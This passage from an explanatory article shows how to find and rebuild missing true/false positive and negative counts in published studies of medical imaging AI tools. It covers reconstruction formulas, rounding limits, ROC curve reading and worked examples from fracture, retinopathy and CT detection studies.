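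Weak enforcement may be another reason. Koçak and colleagues cite research showing that imaging journals rarely require authors to follow AI-specific guidelines. In the systematic review *Artificial intelligence for MRI stroke detection*, only two of the included studies claimed to follow any reporting standard. None mentioned MI-CLAIM, a checklist for clinical AI models, although 17 appeared after its publication in 2020. Publishing a guideline does not seem to achieve much by itself. The average CLAIM score of the glioma papers was 19 in 2018, 21 in both 2019 and 2020, the year CLAIM appeared, and 18 in 2021. Koçak and colleagues did find higher compliance across their 421 studies after CLAIM's publication than before it, but no further rise in later years.

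It is less clear that stricter enforcement would lead more papers to include a cross tabulation. When Radiology made checklists compulsory, the share of papers with a flow diagram rose by 58 percentage points. The share with a cross tabulation rose by only 6 points, compared with 10 points in European Radiology, which encouraged checklists but did not require them. In 2019, 3 of 27 Radiology papers included the table (95% interval about 4% to 28%), so even at the upper limit most papers would lack it. One possible reason is that editors can easily spot a missing flow diagram, whereas a results section full of percentages looks complete, but nobody appears to have tested this.

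The comparison is limited because it follows a single journal before and after one change, with no control group. Flow diagrams also became much more common in European Radiology over the same period, so the new rule may not explain all of the rise in Radiology. Other surveys summarised by Stahl and colleagues suggest modest overall gains. In three of them, papers in journals that had adopted STARD met about one more item than papers elsewhere (17.5 against 16.4 of 30 in one survey of MRI research). A compulsory checklist probably improves papers in general, but there is little sign so far that it fixes the problem of missing counts.

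Some studies lack a two-by-two table because their task has more than two possible answers. A tool for macular degeneration may sort images into normal, dry disease and wet disease, so the paper will naturally print a three-by-three matrix. Zhu and colleagues obtained most of their tables by merging the categories of such matrices. If the question is whether any macular degeneration is present, a dry case that the tool labels as wet counts as a true positive. A survey that looked only for two-by-two tables would unfairly mark down papers that print the full matrix, since they leave out no counts.

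This explanation does not apply to every field. Song and colleagues looked at a yes-or-no question, whether a patient has cardiac amyloidosis, and most of their studies still lacked the table. In pathology, by contrast, studies that compare only diseases with each other have no negative class, so they cannot report specificity for a disease.

Bhandari and colleagues found no correlation between a paper's CLAIM score and the performance it reported, which is mild evidence against the idea that authors hide unflattering counts. The test is weak, though, because it could not include performance that authors chose not to report. Good reporting also brings little visible reward. Bhandari and colleagues found no link between CLAIM scores and citations, and neither journal survey found a significant difference in STARD scores between frequently and infrequently cited papers. Koçak and colleagues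 suggest that poor reporting may come from a lack of knowledge, training or resources, or from a belief that some items are irrelevant, but they did not test these explanations.

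## How to find out which counts are missing

A reader first needs to check everything published with the paper, because the abstract may give only percentages while the four counts are in a figure caption or a supplement. The table below lists what to look for, in order, since each item is hard to interpret without the ones above it.

| Look for | Where authors usually put it |
|---|---|
| Test set: the cases behind the accuracy figures | Methods, under "data split" or "partition"; flow diagram |
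| Unit of analysis | Statistical methods; column headings and table notes |
| P and N in the test set | Table of patient characteristics; paragraph on the reference standard |
| Threshold | Description of the model; caption of the curve behind the AUC |
| The four counts | Confusion-matrix figure and its caption; fractions after percentages; supplement |
| Cases that dropped out | Flow diagram; paragraph on exclusions; table notes |

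The most prominent number in a paper is often the size of the whole data set, most of which developers use to train the model and tune its settings. *Deep learning-based ultrasonographic classification of canine chronic kidney disease* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes 883 ultrasound images of dogs' kidneys, split into training, tuning and test sets at a ratio of about 7:1:1, so the test results come from only about 98 images. In *Independent Evaluation of a Commercial AI Software for Incidental Findings*, a tool that looks for blood clots in the lungs processed 5,042 CT scans. Radiologists reviewed 200 of them and set one aside, so the published sensitivity of 96.4% and specificity of 89.7% describe 199 scans. (How they chose those scans raises a separate problem.) Cross-validation divides the data into, say, five parts and tests on each in turn. The test set is then the whole data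 set, but the published figures are often averages over five separate confusion matrices. Some papers don't make the test set clear, and McGenity and colleagues had to enter "unclear" for the test sets of some of the pathology studies they reviewed.

Some pathology studies count whole slides, while others count patches (small squares cut from a slide) or pixels. One breast cancer tool was trained on 400 slides and tested on 20,000 patches. P and N, the numbers of actual positives and negatives, are useful only if they come from the test set and are in the same unit as the results.

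Vision-language models, which take an image and a text prompt and answer in words, usually give a diagnosis without a score, so they have no threshold to report. *Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Artificial Intelligence in Differentiating Ocular Surface Squamous Neoplasia* reports that its model's single answer per case gives one pair of sensitivity and specificity and no AUC. One two-by-two table therefore summarises all the model's calls. A figure caption in the paper gives the counts, with 33 of 40 tumours on the surface of the eye and 38 of 50 benign growths correctly recognised.

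Counts can also appear in brackets after percentages. *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation* reports one model's sensitivity for lung opacity as 77.8% [200/257] and its specificity as 70.6% [156/221]. Subtracting each numerator from its denominator gives FN = 57 and FP = 65. The denominators add up to 478, as do those for fluid around the lungs (202 and 276), which suggests that both findings were assessed in the same patients.

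The last box of a flow diagram can show exclusions made after the reported "final analysis". *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera* tested a camera that screens for diabetic eye disease in Liberia. The study enrolled 1,612 people and reports that 1,357 entered the final analysis. Of those, 159 had no gradable eye, so the diagnostic analysis covers 1,198 people, or 74% of those enrolled.

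If some counts are still missing after a reader has checked all these places, the omission usually follows one of seven patterns.

### Only diseased cases in the test set

Some investigators test a tool only on images that show the disease. The signs are phrases such as "confirmed cases" in the description of the test set and a single percentage in the results, labeled accuracy or detection rate. Without healthy cases, N is 0, so there are no false positives or true negatives, and specificity is undefined (0 / 0). Accuracy then equals TP / P, which is sensitivity.

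Güler, Grieb and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Accuracy and Stability of Multimodal Large Language Models*, showed four vision-language models X-rays from 65 patients with hand fractures, five times each. GPT-5 Pro had the highest "accuracy", at 64.3%. That figure is a strict sensitivity, because the model also had to name the right type of fracture. The investigators state that they could not assess specificity without controls. A later study from the same group, *AI in Hand and Wrist Radiography* (Güler, Kraus and colleagues, 2026), tested five models on 50 wrist fractures and correctly called the result sensitivity, which ranged from 39.6% to 99.6%. This figure is still hard to judge, because a model that answered "fracture" every time would score 100%.

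Some models report a fracture in most X-rays, whether or not there is one. In *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline*, GPT-4o assessed the wrists of 500 children with a fracture and 500 without. It flagged 427 of the fractured wrists and 428 of the healthy ones. A test on the fractures alone would have given an "accuracy" of 85.4%, but accuracy on all 1,000 children was 49.9%, with a specificity of 14.4%. *Temporal Reproducibility of Fracture Interpretation in Forensic Radiography* (Aydogan, Köksal and colleagues, 2026) compared three models on 150 X-rays with fractures and 150 without. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest sensitivity, 81.3%, and would have ranked first without the controls, but its specificity was by far the lowest, at 11.3%. ChatGPT-5.2 had a sensitivity of 70.0% and a specificity of 96.0%.

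A lack of controls is not always obvious. *New frontiers in radiologic interpretation* (Bulut, Öz and colleagues, 2025) reports the "overall accuracy" of three models on 172 patients, all of whom had a collapsed lung, and discusses the missing control group only among its limitations. *The Accuracy of ChatGPT-4o in Interpreting Chest and Abdominal X-Ray Images* (Lacaita, Galijasevic and colleagues, 2025) lists specificity in its methods, but its main result is that the model identified 345 of 500 "pathologies" (69%). When specificity appears in the methods but not in the results, the test set may have contained no healthy cases.

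### Only precision, recall and F1

If a paper gives precision, recall and F1 but neither specificity nor N, the missing count is TN. In the running example, TP = 80, FP = 90 and FN = 20 determine all three figures. With 900 healthy patients, TN is 810 and specificity is 90%, but with 180, TN would be 90 and specificity 50%. A reader therefore can't tell from the three figures whether the tool wrongly flags one healthy patient in ten or one in two.

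The F1 score also depends on which class counts as positive. Baygin and colleagues give an example with 50 cases in one class and 950 in the other, where the classifier gets 40 and 930 right. F1 is 0.727 if the small class is positive and 0.984 if the large one is. A very high F1 score in a study of a rare disease may therefore measure how well the tool recognises healthy people.

One more figure, such as N or the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), can be enough to determine TN. The MCC runs from −1 to 1 and uses all four counts. In the running example, it is 0.559 with 900 healthy patients and 0.294 with 180.

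### Only accuracy or AUC

Sensitivity and specificity can't be calculated from accuracy alone, and accuracy misleads most when disease is rare. *Incidental pulmonary embolism detection on routine contrast-enhanced computed tomography* (O'Herlihy, Gorman and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a commercial tool for finding lung clots on scans ordered for other reasons at a Dublin hospital. The tool was 99.6% accurate on the scans it analysed but found only 21 of 32 clots. A tool that never raised an alert would have been 99.3% accurate.

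A paper that reports AUC alone will show a curve, or just a number, and state no threshold. Żerdziński, Janiec and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Detecting Aortic Arch Calcification on Chest Radiographs*, reviewed three studies of tools that look for calcium in the wall of the aorta, the body's main artery. They could extract or rebuild a two-by-two table for only one. In one study, a tool with an AUC of 0.85 had a sensitivity of 95.9% and a specificity of 73.5%. In another, a tool with an AUC of 0.81 had a sensitivity of 22% and a specificity of 99%. Among 100 patients with the condition and 900 without it, the first tool would find about 96 cases and raise about 240 false alarms, while the second would find 22 and raise 9. The tools would serve quite different purposes, which the small gap between their AUCs doesn't show.

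### Averages over several classes

When a tool sorts images into three or more categories, each category has its own sensitivity and specificity, but authors often publish only an average. Baygin and colleagues apply the three common ways of calculating this average to one classifier with 1,000 cases: 800 in class A, 150 in class B and 50 in class C.

| Figure | How it is calculated | Value |
|---|---|---|
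| F1 for A, B and C | Each class against the rest | 0.944, 0.733, 0.444 |
| Macro F1 | Plain mean of the three | 0.707 |
| Weighted F1 | Mean weighted by class size | 0.888 |
| Micro F1 | From TP, FP and FN added up over the classes | 0.890 |
| Accuracy | Share of all cases classified correctly | 0.890 |

Micro F1 equals accuracy because every misclassified image is a false negative for its true class and a false positive for the class the tool chose. Summed over the classes, FP and FN are therefore equal, so micro-averaged precision, recall and F1 are all the same number as accuracy. Four identical values in a paper may thus give only one piece of information. The micro and weighted averages also hide how badly this classifier does on class C, which in a medical study could well be the cancer.

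Yu and colleagues' best model separated dogs with advanced kidney disease from the rest with accuracy, precision, recall and F1 all at 0.85. If these are micro averages, they don't determine sensitivity. Suppose that 30 of 100 images show advanced disease and the model gets 85 right. If all 15 errors are missed cases, sensitivity is 50% and specificity 100%. If all 15 are false alarms, sensitivity is 100% and specificity 79%. The four figures would also match if the test set had equal numbers of diseased and healthy cases and the model made as many misses as false alarms. Sensitivity and specificity would then both be 85%. This is plausible because Yu and colleagues write that they balanced their data, and readers can check it against the confusion matrices in the supplement.

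The full matrix, with one row and one column for each class, supplies the missing counts. An average reported without its averaging rule is of little use, even for comparing papers.

### Lesion detection, where true negatives cannot be counted

Some tools mark the position of each suspected lesion instead of giving one answer per scan. On a lung scan, a marked nodule (a small round spot) is a true positive, an unmarked nodule is a false negative, and a mark on normal tissue is a false positive. True negatives have no natural count, because nobody can say how many places in a lung do not contain a nodule.

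If a tool examines 100 scans containing 120 nodules, marks 96 of the nodules, and makes 150 marks elsewhere, its sensitivity is 80% and its PPV is 39%. Dividing each scan into 1,000 squares and counting every square without a nodule as a negative case gives a specificity of 99.85%. Using 10,000 squares gives 99.985%. Because specificity calculated this way depends on the size of the squares, it is of little use for judging the tool. Studies of lesion detection therefore usually report false positives per scan, which is 1.5 here, and the absence of a lesion-level specificity is not a flaw.

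But the average number of false marks per scan isn't enough to work out per-scan specificity, which is the share of nodule-free scans without a mark. If 40 of the 100 scans have no nodules, the 150 false marks could appear on all 40 or only on the other 60, so the specificity could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

Singh, Gunda and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, reviewed studies of radiologists reading chest CT with and without software help. Readers found 1.39 times as many nodules with the software. Five studies reported false positives per scan, and four of these reported more with the software than without it. However, four of the five gave no standard deviation, so Singh and colleagues could not combine the results. Their review therefore has a pooled estimate for nodules found but none for false positives. The studies also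 used different minimum nodule sizes, such as 3 mm and 5 mm, which determine which nodules count towards P.

It is fair to ask authors of such studies for:

- the number of scans, the number of lesions, and the number of scans without any lesion;
- TP, FN and the total number of false marks, with some measure of how these vary between scans;
- the rule for a hit (how close to the lesion a mark must be) and the smallest lesion that counts;
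- the threshold, or sensitivity at several rates of false positives;
- a two-by-two table per scan or per patient, in which a lesion-free scan without marks is a true negative.

The last request matters most to a clinic because a patient with one false mark may need a further scan, just as a patient with three may.

### A change of unit between totals and results

Authors may describe the test set in patients but give the results in images, eyes or lesions. The published P and N then count patients, so they cannot be used with the published sensitivity and specificity. You can detect this when a reported count and its percentage do not match the stated total.

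*Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* covers 343 participants, whose 686 eyes were photographed. It reports that the tool identified diabetic eye disease in 124 (18.2%) of participants, but 124 of 343 is 36.2%. The reported percentage fits a denominator of 682, the number of eyes the tool could grade, so the 124 must be eyes.

A reader cannot convert between results per eye and results per person without more information. Suppose 100 people have the disease in both eyes and a tool flags 140 of the 200 eyes. Sensitivity per eye is 70%. If a person counts as detected when the tool flags either eye, sensitivity per person could be as low as 70%, if the tool flags both eyes in 70 people, or as high as 100%, if it flags at least one eye in everyone.

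The kidney study has the same difficulty. Yu and colleagues report how many dogs were at each stage of disease, with 64 of the 198 at the two most advanced stages, but they tested the model on images. Each dog had between four and five images on average, and sicker dogs may have had more or fewer. Applying the published recall to the 64 dogs and the other 134 would therefore not give the correct counts for the images.

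### Rejected or unreadable scans left out of the denominator

Many tools return no answer for some scans, because the image is poor or the software fails. If a paper reports sensitivity only for the remaining cases, its two-by-two table can be complete and correct but describe a smaller group than the one the tool is meant for. Typical signs are the phrase "among gradable images" and a total in the flow diagram that exceeds P + N.

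O'Herlihy and colleagues report results both with and without the scans the tool did not analyse. Of 5,523 eligible scans, the tool did not analyse 1,179 (21.3%), largely because of a fault in how the hospital's system sent it certain types of scan. Sensitivity was 21/32 (65.6%) on the analysed scans. Three more patients with clots had scans that were not analysed, so sensitivity on all eligible scans was 21/35 (60.0%). Accuracy was 99.6% either way, so readers could not have detected the problem from accuracy alone.

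In *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care*, the investigators print two complete tables, which is the best solution.

| | TP | FN | FP | TN | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 14 | 5 | 31 | 286 | 73.7% | 90.2% |
| Without poor-quality images | 12 | 3 | 29 | 230 | 80.0% | 88.8% |

With so few diseased cases, the difference in sensitivity could be due to chance. The tables do show that 62 of the 336 cases, including four of the 19 with disease, had poor-quality images.

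Whether an unreadable scan should count as an error depends on what happens to the patient next. In Dublin, a scan that the tool did not analyse raised no alert, so O'Herlihy and colleagues reasonably counted it as a negative call. In screening for diabetic eye disease, an unreadable photograph often leads to a referral instead. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports a sensitivity of 97.0% for severe disease among gradable photographs. Four misses at that sensitivity imply about 133 cases, but human graders found 146, so the tool apparently could not grade about 13 of them. Counting those as missed would lower sensitivity to about 88%. But the programme refers everyone whose photograph is ungradable, and all 146 patients were referred. Ungradable photographs do create extra work for the clinics. The tool could not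 grade 947 of the 4,537 photographs, more than the 674 in which it found moderate or worse disease. Human graders could not grade 596.

Brant and colleagues also included only photographs on which all three graders reached a consensus. Such exclusions are easy to overlook because they concern the reference standard, not the tool. They tend to remove difficult cases, so they probably make the tool look somewhat better than it is.

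Excluded cases are rarely a random sample. In the Liberian study, 28 of the 80 people with known diabetes (35%) had no gradable eye, compared with about 10% of the others, so the people most at risk of the disease were the most likely to be left out of the table. Some exclusions are justified, though. In the evaluation of 5,042 scans, the software rejected 61, and 27 of those showed the wrong part of the body.

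## Rebuilding missing counts from the figures that are given

The two-by-two table has four unknowns, so rebuilding it normally takes four independent figures, at least one of which must be a count, such as the number of scans. Percentages alone give only the proportions between the counts. For example, a table of TP 80, FN 20, FP 90 and TN 810 has the same sensitivity, specificity, PPV and accuracy as a table with every count ten times as large.

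### Combinations that are enough

The easiest case is a paper that gives sensitivity, specificity and both class totals, as in the earlier example of 1,000 chest scans. Some papers instead give the prevalence and the grand total T, in which case P is prevalence × T. Taylor's *Tip for data extraction in meta-analysis*, a series of posts from the Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine in Oxford, applies this to a blood test for heart failure in 205 people, with a prevalence of 34%, sensitivity of 97% and specificity of 44%. Multiplying out gives 67.6 true positives, 2.1 false negatives, 75.8 false positives and 59.5 true negatives, which Taylor rounds to 68, 2, 76 and 59 so that they add up to 205. It is tidier to round P first (to 70, leaving N = 135) and get FN and FP by subtraction, because the totals then always agree.

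The table below lists eight combinations of figures that are enough to rebuild the missing counts, with the result for the 1,000 chest scans. In a later post, Taylor lists the six that do not use accuracy.

| Figures given | Key step | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, specificity, P, N | TP = sensitivity × P; TN = specificity × N | TP 80, TN 810 |
| Recall, precision, P, N | TP = recall × P; TP + FP = TP / precision | TP 80, 170 flagged |
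| Specificity, NPV, P, N | TN = specificity × N; TN + FN = TN / NPV | TN 810, 830 not flagged |
| PPV, NPV, P, N | TP + FP = (P − (1 − NPV) × T) / (PPV + NPV − 1) | 170 flagged |
| Sensitivity, specificity, PPV, T | Prevalence = PPV(1 − spec) / (sens(1 − PPV) + PPV(1 − spec)) | 10% |
| Sensitivity, specificity, NPV, T | Prevalence = spec(1 − NPV) / (NPV(1 − sens) + spec(1 − NPV)) | 10% |
| Sensitivity, specificity, accuracy, T | Prevalence = (accuracy − specificity) / (sensitivity − specificity) | 10% |
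| Accuracy, precision, recall, T | TP = (1 − accuracy) × T / (1/recall + 1/precision − 2) | TP 80 |

The formula with accuracy starts from the weighted average behind that measure:

accuracy = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × specificity

Solving for prevalence gives the formula in the table. In the running example, prevalence is (0.89 − 0.90) / (0.80 − 0.90) = 0.10. Accuracy lies a tenth of the way from specificity to sensitivity, so a tenth of the cases have the disease. With T = 1,000, P is 100 and N is 900, and the first row of the table gives the remaining counts.

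The last row starts from the number of errors. An accuracy of 89% on 1,000 scans means 110 errors, so the false negatives (FN) and false positives (FP) add up to 110. FN equals TP × (1/recall − 1), and FP equals TP × (1/precision − 1). Substituting these into the sum leaves TP as the only unknown. If a paper gives F1 and recall but no precision, the reader can first calculate precision as F1 × recall / (2 × recall − F1).

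These formulas hold only if all the figures describe the same cases at the same threshold. Taylor, Mahtani and Aronson (2021), in *Extracting data from diagnostic test accuracy studies for meta-analysis*, warn that figures may disagree if some participants do not complete the study. Averages from cross-validation cause a similar problem. In one of the constructed examples from Baygin and colleagues, the prevalence calculated from scores averaged over five folds is 21.3%, but the prevalence in the pooled data is 20%.

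### A worked case: inhaled objects on CT

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Automated detection of radiolucent foreign body aspiration on chest CT*, tested a tool that looks for inhaled objects, such as fragments of bone, that do not show up on ordinary X-rays. Their independent test set came from a hospital in Wuhan and had 14 patients with an object in the airways, which doctors had confirmed with a camera, and 56 controls. For the tool, the paper's text gives an accuracy of 90.0%, a precision of 76.9% and a recall of 71.4%. The counts follow in four steps:

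- TP = 0.714 × 14 = 9.996, so 10, and FN = 14 − 10 = 4
- cases flagged = 10 / 0.769 = 13.004, so 13, and FP = 13 − 10 = 3
- TN = 56 − 3 = 53
- as a check, accuracy = (10 + 53) / 70 = 90.0%

Specificity is therefore 53/56, or 94.6%, with a 95% interval of about 85% to 98%.

The paper does print these four counts in a table comparing the tool with three radiologists, so a reader can confirm the reconstruction. The table reports accuracy, precision, recall and F1, but not specificity. The radiologists, who settled disagreements by consensus, found only 5 of the 14 objects and raised no false alarms. The abstract compares recall and F1, and the tool scores higher on both. The radiologists had higher specificity, clearing all 56 controls while the tool cleared 53. A difference of three patients could easily be due to chance, but someone deciding whether to use the tool would want to see it.

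The table also lists the 10 true positives as "14.3%", which is 10 out of 70. A note below the table gives 70 as the denominator but then, inconsistently, gives 14 for true positives and false negatives. A reader who had only the percentage and the second half of that note would calculate 14.3% of 14 and get two true positives instead of 10.

Reconstruction is more useful for the paper's age groups, for which the text gives only percentages and group sizes. For the 12 patients under 40, accuracy was 83.3%, so there were two errors. Precision and recall were both 75.0%, and the last formula in the table above gives TP = 2 / (1.333 + 1.333 − 2) = 3. For the 58 older patients, accuracy was 91.4%, precision 77.8% and recall 70.0%, so there were five errors and TP is 7.

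| Age group | TP | FN | FP | TN | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 87.5% |
| 40 and over | 7 | 3 | 2 | 46 | 95.8% |
| Total | 10 | 4 | 3 | 53 | 94.6% |

The rebuilt counts for the two age groups add up exactly to the published table. Liu and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the groups and concluded that the tool works well across ages. But the 75% recall in younger patients is based on four people, and its 95% interval runs from about 30% to 95%. A comparison of four patients with ten would miss all but the largest differences, so the conclusion is much too strong.

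### Combinations that never suffice

*The Prevalence of Errors in Machine Learning Experiments* (2019) describes an attempt to rebuild the table behind each of 2,456 published results. For 823 of them, about a third, the papers gave too little information. The following sets of figures fall short however precisely authors report them:

- any number of percentages without a count, because the size of the table stays unknown;
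- sensitivity and specificity with only the grand total, because the split between P and N stays unknown;
- PPV and NPV with only the grand total, for the same reason;
- precision, recall and F1 with P but without N or the grand total, because TN stays unknown;
- an AUC, even with P and N, because it belongs to no particular threshold.

Extra measures do not help to rebuild the counts if they were calculated from figures already reported. Balanced accuracy, the likelihood ratios and Youden's index (sensitivity + specificity − 1) all follow from sensitivity and specificity, so a paper that lists all of these still provides only two independent figures.

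Small test sets are a partial exception, because counts must be whole numbers. Suppose the foreign-body paper had given only a total of 70, a sensitivity of 71.4% and a specificity of 94.6%. With at most 70 patients, a sensitivity of 71.4% is possible only if P is a multiple of 7. Of those multiples, only 14 leaves a number of controls that can give a specificity of 94.6%. These three figures would then determine the whole table, although the algebra alone requires a fourth. In a test set of several thousand scans, many values of P would fit.

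### What rounding does to the answer

Published figures are rounded, and some of the formulas greatly magnify the rounding error. Suppose the paper on the 1,000 chest scans gives a sensitivity of 0.80, a specificity of 0.90 and an accuracy of 0.89, each of which could be off by as much as 0.005. Baygin and colleagues calculate that these figures are compatible with any prevalence from 0 to 20%. The formula for prevalence divides the difference between specificity and accuracy by the difference between specificity and sensitivity. The first difference is only 0.01, and rounding could change it by that much. Dividing by the second, 0.10, makes that error ten times larger.

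All three of the tables below have 1,000 cases and give 0.80, 0.90 and 0.89 after rounding.

| P | TP | FN | FP | TN | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 12 | 3 | 103 | 882 | 10.4% |
| 100 | 80 | 20 | 90 | 810 | 47.1% |
| 180 | 144 | 36 | 78 | 742 | 64.9% |

Putting the rounded figures into the formula gives a prevalence of exactly 10%, with no sign that the PPV might be 10% or 65%. With four decimals (0.8000, 0.9000 and 0.8900), the prevalence must lie between 9.9% and 10.1%. The range of possible prevalences also widens as sensitivity and specificity get closer together. For a sensitivity of 0.95, a specificity of 0.80 and an accuracy of 0.83, Baygin and colleagues get a range of 13.3% to 26.7%. For 0.91, 0.90 and 0.90, any prevalence is possible.

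Knowing P and N removes most of this uncertainty. With 100 diseased and 900 healthy cases, a sensitivity of 0.80 allows only TP = 80, while a specificity of 0.90 allows any TN from 806 to 814. Nine tables fit these figures, and their PPVs range only from 46.0% to 48.2%. As a rule of thumb, a percentage rounded to a whole number determines its numerator if the denominator is 100 or less, and a percentage rounded to one decimal place does so if the denominator is 1,000 or less.

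The safest method is therefore to list every whole-number table that fits:

1. Take every possible value of TP from 0 to P and every possible value of TN from 0 to N. If only the grand total is known, repeat this for every possible P.
2. Calculate each published measure from the resulting table and round it as the paper does.
3. Keep the table if every rounded measure matches.
4. Report the lowest and highest value of whatever the paper left out.

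A short script can try every possible set of counts in seconds, and existing software tests published scores in a similar way. There are 62,196 ways to divide 70 patients among the four cells, and only one of them gives an accuracy of 90.0%, a precision of 76.9% and a recall of 71.4%. Taylor's heart failure example has three solutions, but they differ too little to matter. P, the number of actual positives, could be 69 or 70, and TP, FN, FP and TN could be 68, 2, 76 and 59; 68, 2, 75 and 60; or 67, 2, 76 and 60.

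Rounding errors sometimes matter a great deal. In another post, Taylor works out a missing specificity for a blood test of heart function in 269 people, 16 of whom had the condition. The study reported a sensitivity of 94% and an NPV of 99%, and the formula yields a specificity of 37%. But many whole-number tables fit these figures. A sensitivity of 94% means the test detected 15 of the 16 people with the condition, so FN is 1. An NPV that rounds to 99% then allows any TN from 66 to 198, so specificity could be anywhere from 26% to 78%. Predictive values close to 100% are unreliable for reconstructing counts because the calculation depends on their distance from 100%, which rounding can change by half.

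Sometimes no set of counts fits the published figures. Liu and colleagues compared simpler versions of their tool on the same 70 patients and reported an accuracy of 72.3% for the most basic one. No whole number of correct answers out of 70 gives that figure, since 50 is 71.4% and 51 is 72.9%. It may be an average over several runs, in which case there is no single two-by-two table to rebuild.

### Reading a point off a published curve

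When a paper gives only an AUC and a plot of the ROC curve (the curve of sensitivity against false-positive rate), a reader can take a sensitivity and specificity from the plot. Programs such as WebPlotDigitizer make this fairly precise. The user loads the image, clicks on a few known values along the axes and then on a point on the curve, and the program returns the point's coordinates. The vertical position is the sensitivity, and the horizontal position is 1 − specificity. A point at 0.10 across and 0.80 up, with P = 100 and N = 900, gives TP = 80 and FP = 90. Misreading the horizontal position by 0.01 would change FP by 9.

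The smallest steps in an unsmoothed ROC curve give an estimate of the number of diseased cases (P) and healthy cases (N), provided that few cases share the same score. As the threshold falls, each diseased case that crosses it raises the curve by 1/P, and each healthy case moves it right by 1/N. For the foreign-body test set, the steps would be 7.1 percentage points high and 1.8 wide.

Choosing a point on the curve is harder than reading its values. If the study marked the threshold it used, that is the point to take; otherwise, reviewers often take the best one. *Diagnostic performance of deep learning for predicting glioma isocitrate dehydrogenase* (Farahani, Hejazi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed tools that predict genetic features of brain tumours from MRI. When a study did not give its counts, the reviewers first emailed its authors, which is always worth trying. If only a curve was available,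 they took the point closest to the top-left corner, where sensitivity and specificity would both be 100%. They call this the Youden index, but the point with the highest Youden index can be different. A sensitivity of 95% with a specificity of 70% has a higher index than 80% with 84% (0.65 against 0.64), yet the second point is closer to the corner.

Either choice tends to overstate the tool's accuracy, partly because the tool may not run at that threshold. In the 2,000 constructed cases from Baygin and colleagues, the tool missed 36 of the 200 diseased cases at the default threshold of 0.5. It missed only 22 at a threshold of 0.415, which they chose on separate data to maximise the Youden index, but specificity fell from 94.0% to 90.2%. A reader who picked the best point on the curve would count 22 misses even if hospitals ran the tool at 0.5.

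Chance adds to the effect, because the curve from any one test set varies around the curve that a very large test set would give, and picking the best point favours places where it happens to be too high. *Bias in sensitivity and specificity* (2008) warns of the same bias in studies that choose a cut-off from their own data, and *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* measures it by drawing many samples from a large database of depression questionnaire results. Picking the best cut-off in each sample overstated sensitivity by an average of 6.4 percentage points with 100 participants, 4.9 with 200, 2.2 with 500 and 1.8 with 1,000. Specificity was off by less than one point at every sample size. The size of the bias may differ for imaging tools, but the mechanism is the same for any test that turns a score into a yes or no.

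Sample sizes in the brain-tumour review ranged from 41 to 2,776 patients, so some of the studies were small enough for a bias of several points. Where a study tested several models, Farahani and colleagues also used the best-performing one in their main analysis, which adds further upward bias. A reader with only a curve can avoid most of this bias by fixing one value beforehand, such as a specificity of 90%, and reading off the sensitivity there, so that the point isn't chosen for its good results. The result still isn't the tool's performance in use.

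### A reconstruction that went wrong

*Deep learning applications in myocardial perfusion imaging, a systematic review and meta-analysis* (Alskaf, Dutta and colleagues, 2022) reviews AI tools that read scans of blood flow to the heart muscle. Most of the studies did not give the four counts, so the reviewers generated a two-by-two table for each of the 13 studies in their meta-analysis. According to their methods section, they calculated FN from the sample size, S, using sensitivity, and FP from S using specificity. They then subtracted FN from S to get TN, and FP from S to get TP.

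For a study of 100 patients with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, that procedure gives:

- FN = 100 × (1 − 0.80) = 20
- FP = 100 × (1 − 0.90) = 10
- TN = 100 − 20 = 80
- TP = 100 − 10 = 90

The table adds up to 200 patients, twice as many as the study had. The procedure doubles the total for every study, because it makes both FN + TN and FP + TP equal to S. It wrongly applies the whole sample size to both classes, although each percentage has its own denominator.

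The description also crosses the subtractions by pairing FN with TN, when FN and TP should add up to the number of diseased patients. Recalculated from the table above, sensitivity is 90/110, or 81.8%, and specificity is 80/90, or 88.9%. The error grows as sensitivity and specificity move further apart. A study with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 60% would appear to have a sensitivity of 70.4% and a specificity of 92.3%.

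The crossed subtraction may be only a slip in the write-up. If the reviewers subtracted FN from S to get TP, the table for the 100 patients would be TP 80, FN 20, FP 10 and TN 90. Sensitivity and specificity would then be right, but the total would still be 200, with exactly half the patients diseased. If 30 of the 100 patients had the disease and 70 did not, the correct table would be TP 24, FN 6, FP 7 and TN 63, and the 95% interval for sensitivity would run from about 63% to 91%. The inflated table would give 71% to 87%, which overstates the study's precision. It is unclear how much this affected the review's pooled AUC of 0.859.

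A reader can catch this kind of error by adding up the four counts and comparing the sum with the number of cases. It also helps to check where the class totals came from. Farahani and colleagues write that they rebuilt tables from sensitivity, specificity and total sample size "using standard formulas". Those three figures are not enough to recover the counts, so the reviewers presumably also used the number of patients with each genetic feature, though they don't mention it in their description.

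### Lower and upper limits

When the published figures are too few or fit too many tables, a reader can still work out the worst and best values they allow. A common example is a paper that gives only accuracy, P and N. On the 1,000 chest scans, an accuracy of 89% means 110 errors, so the tool could have missed anywhere from none to all 100 of the positive cases. Sensitivity could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 100%, while specificity must lie between 87.8% and 98.9%. An accuracy of 97% would mean 30 errors, so sensitivity would be at least 70%.

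The general formula assumes that every error falls in one group:

minimum for the group = 1 − (1 − overall figure) / (the group's share of the cases)

The minimum possible sensitivity is 1 − (1 − accuracy) / prevalence, or 0 if that result is negative. At 97% accuracy and 10% prevalence, the minimum is 1 − 0.03 / 0.10 = 70%. At the same accuracy, the minimum is lower for rarer diseases.

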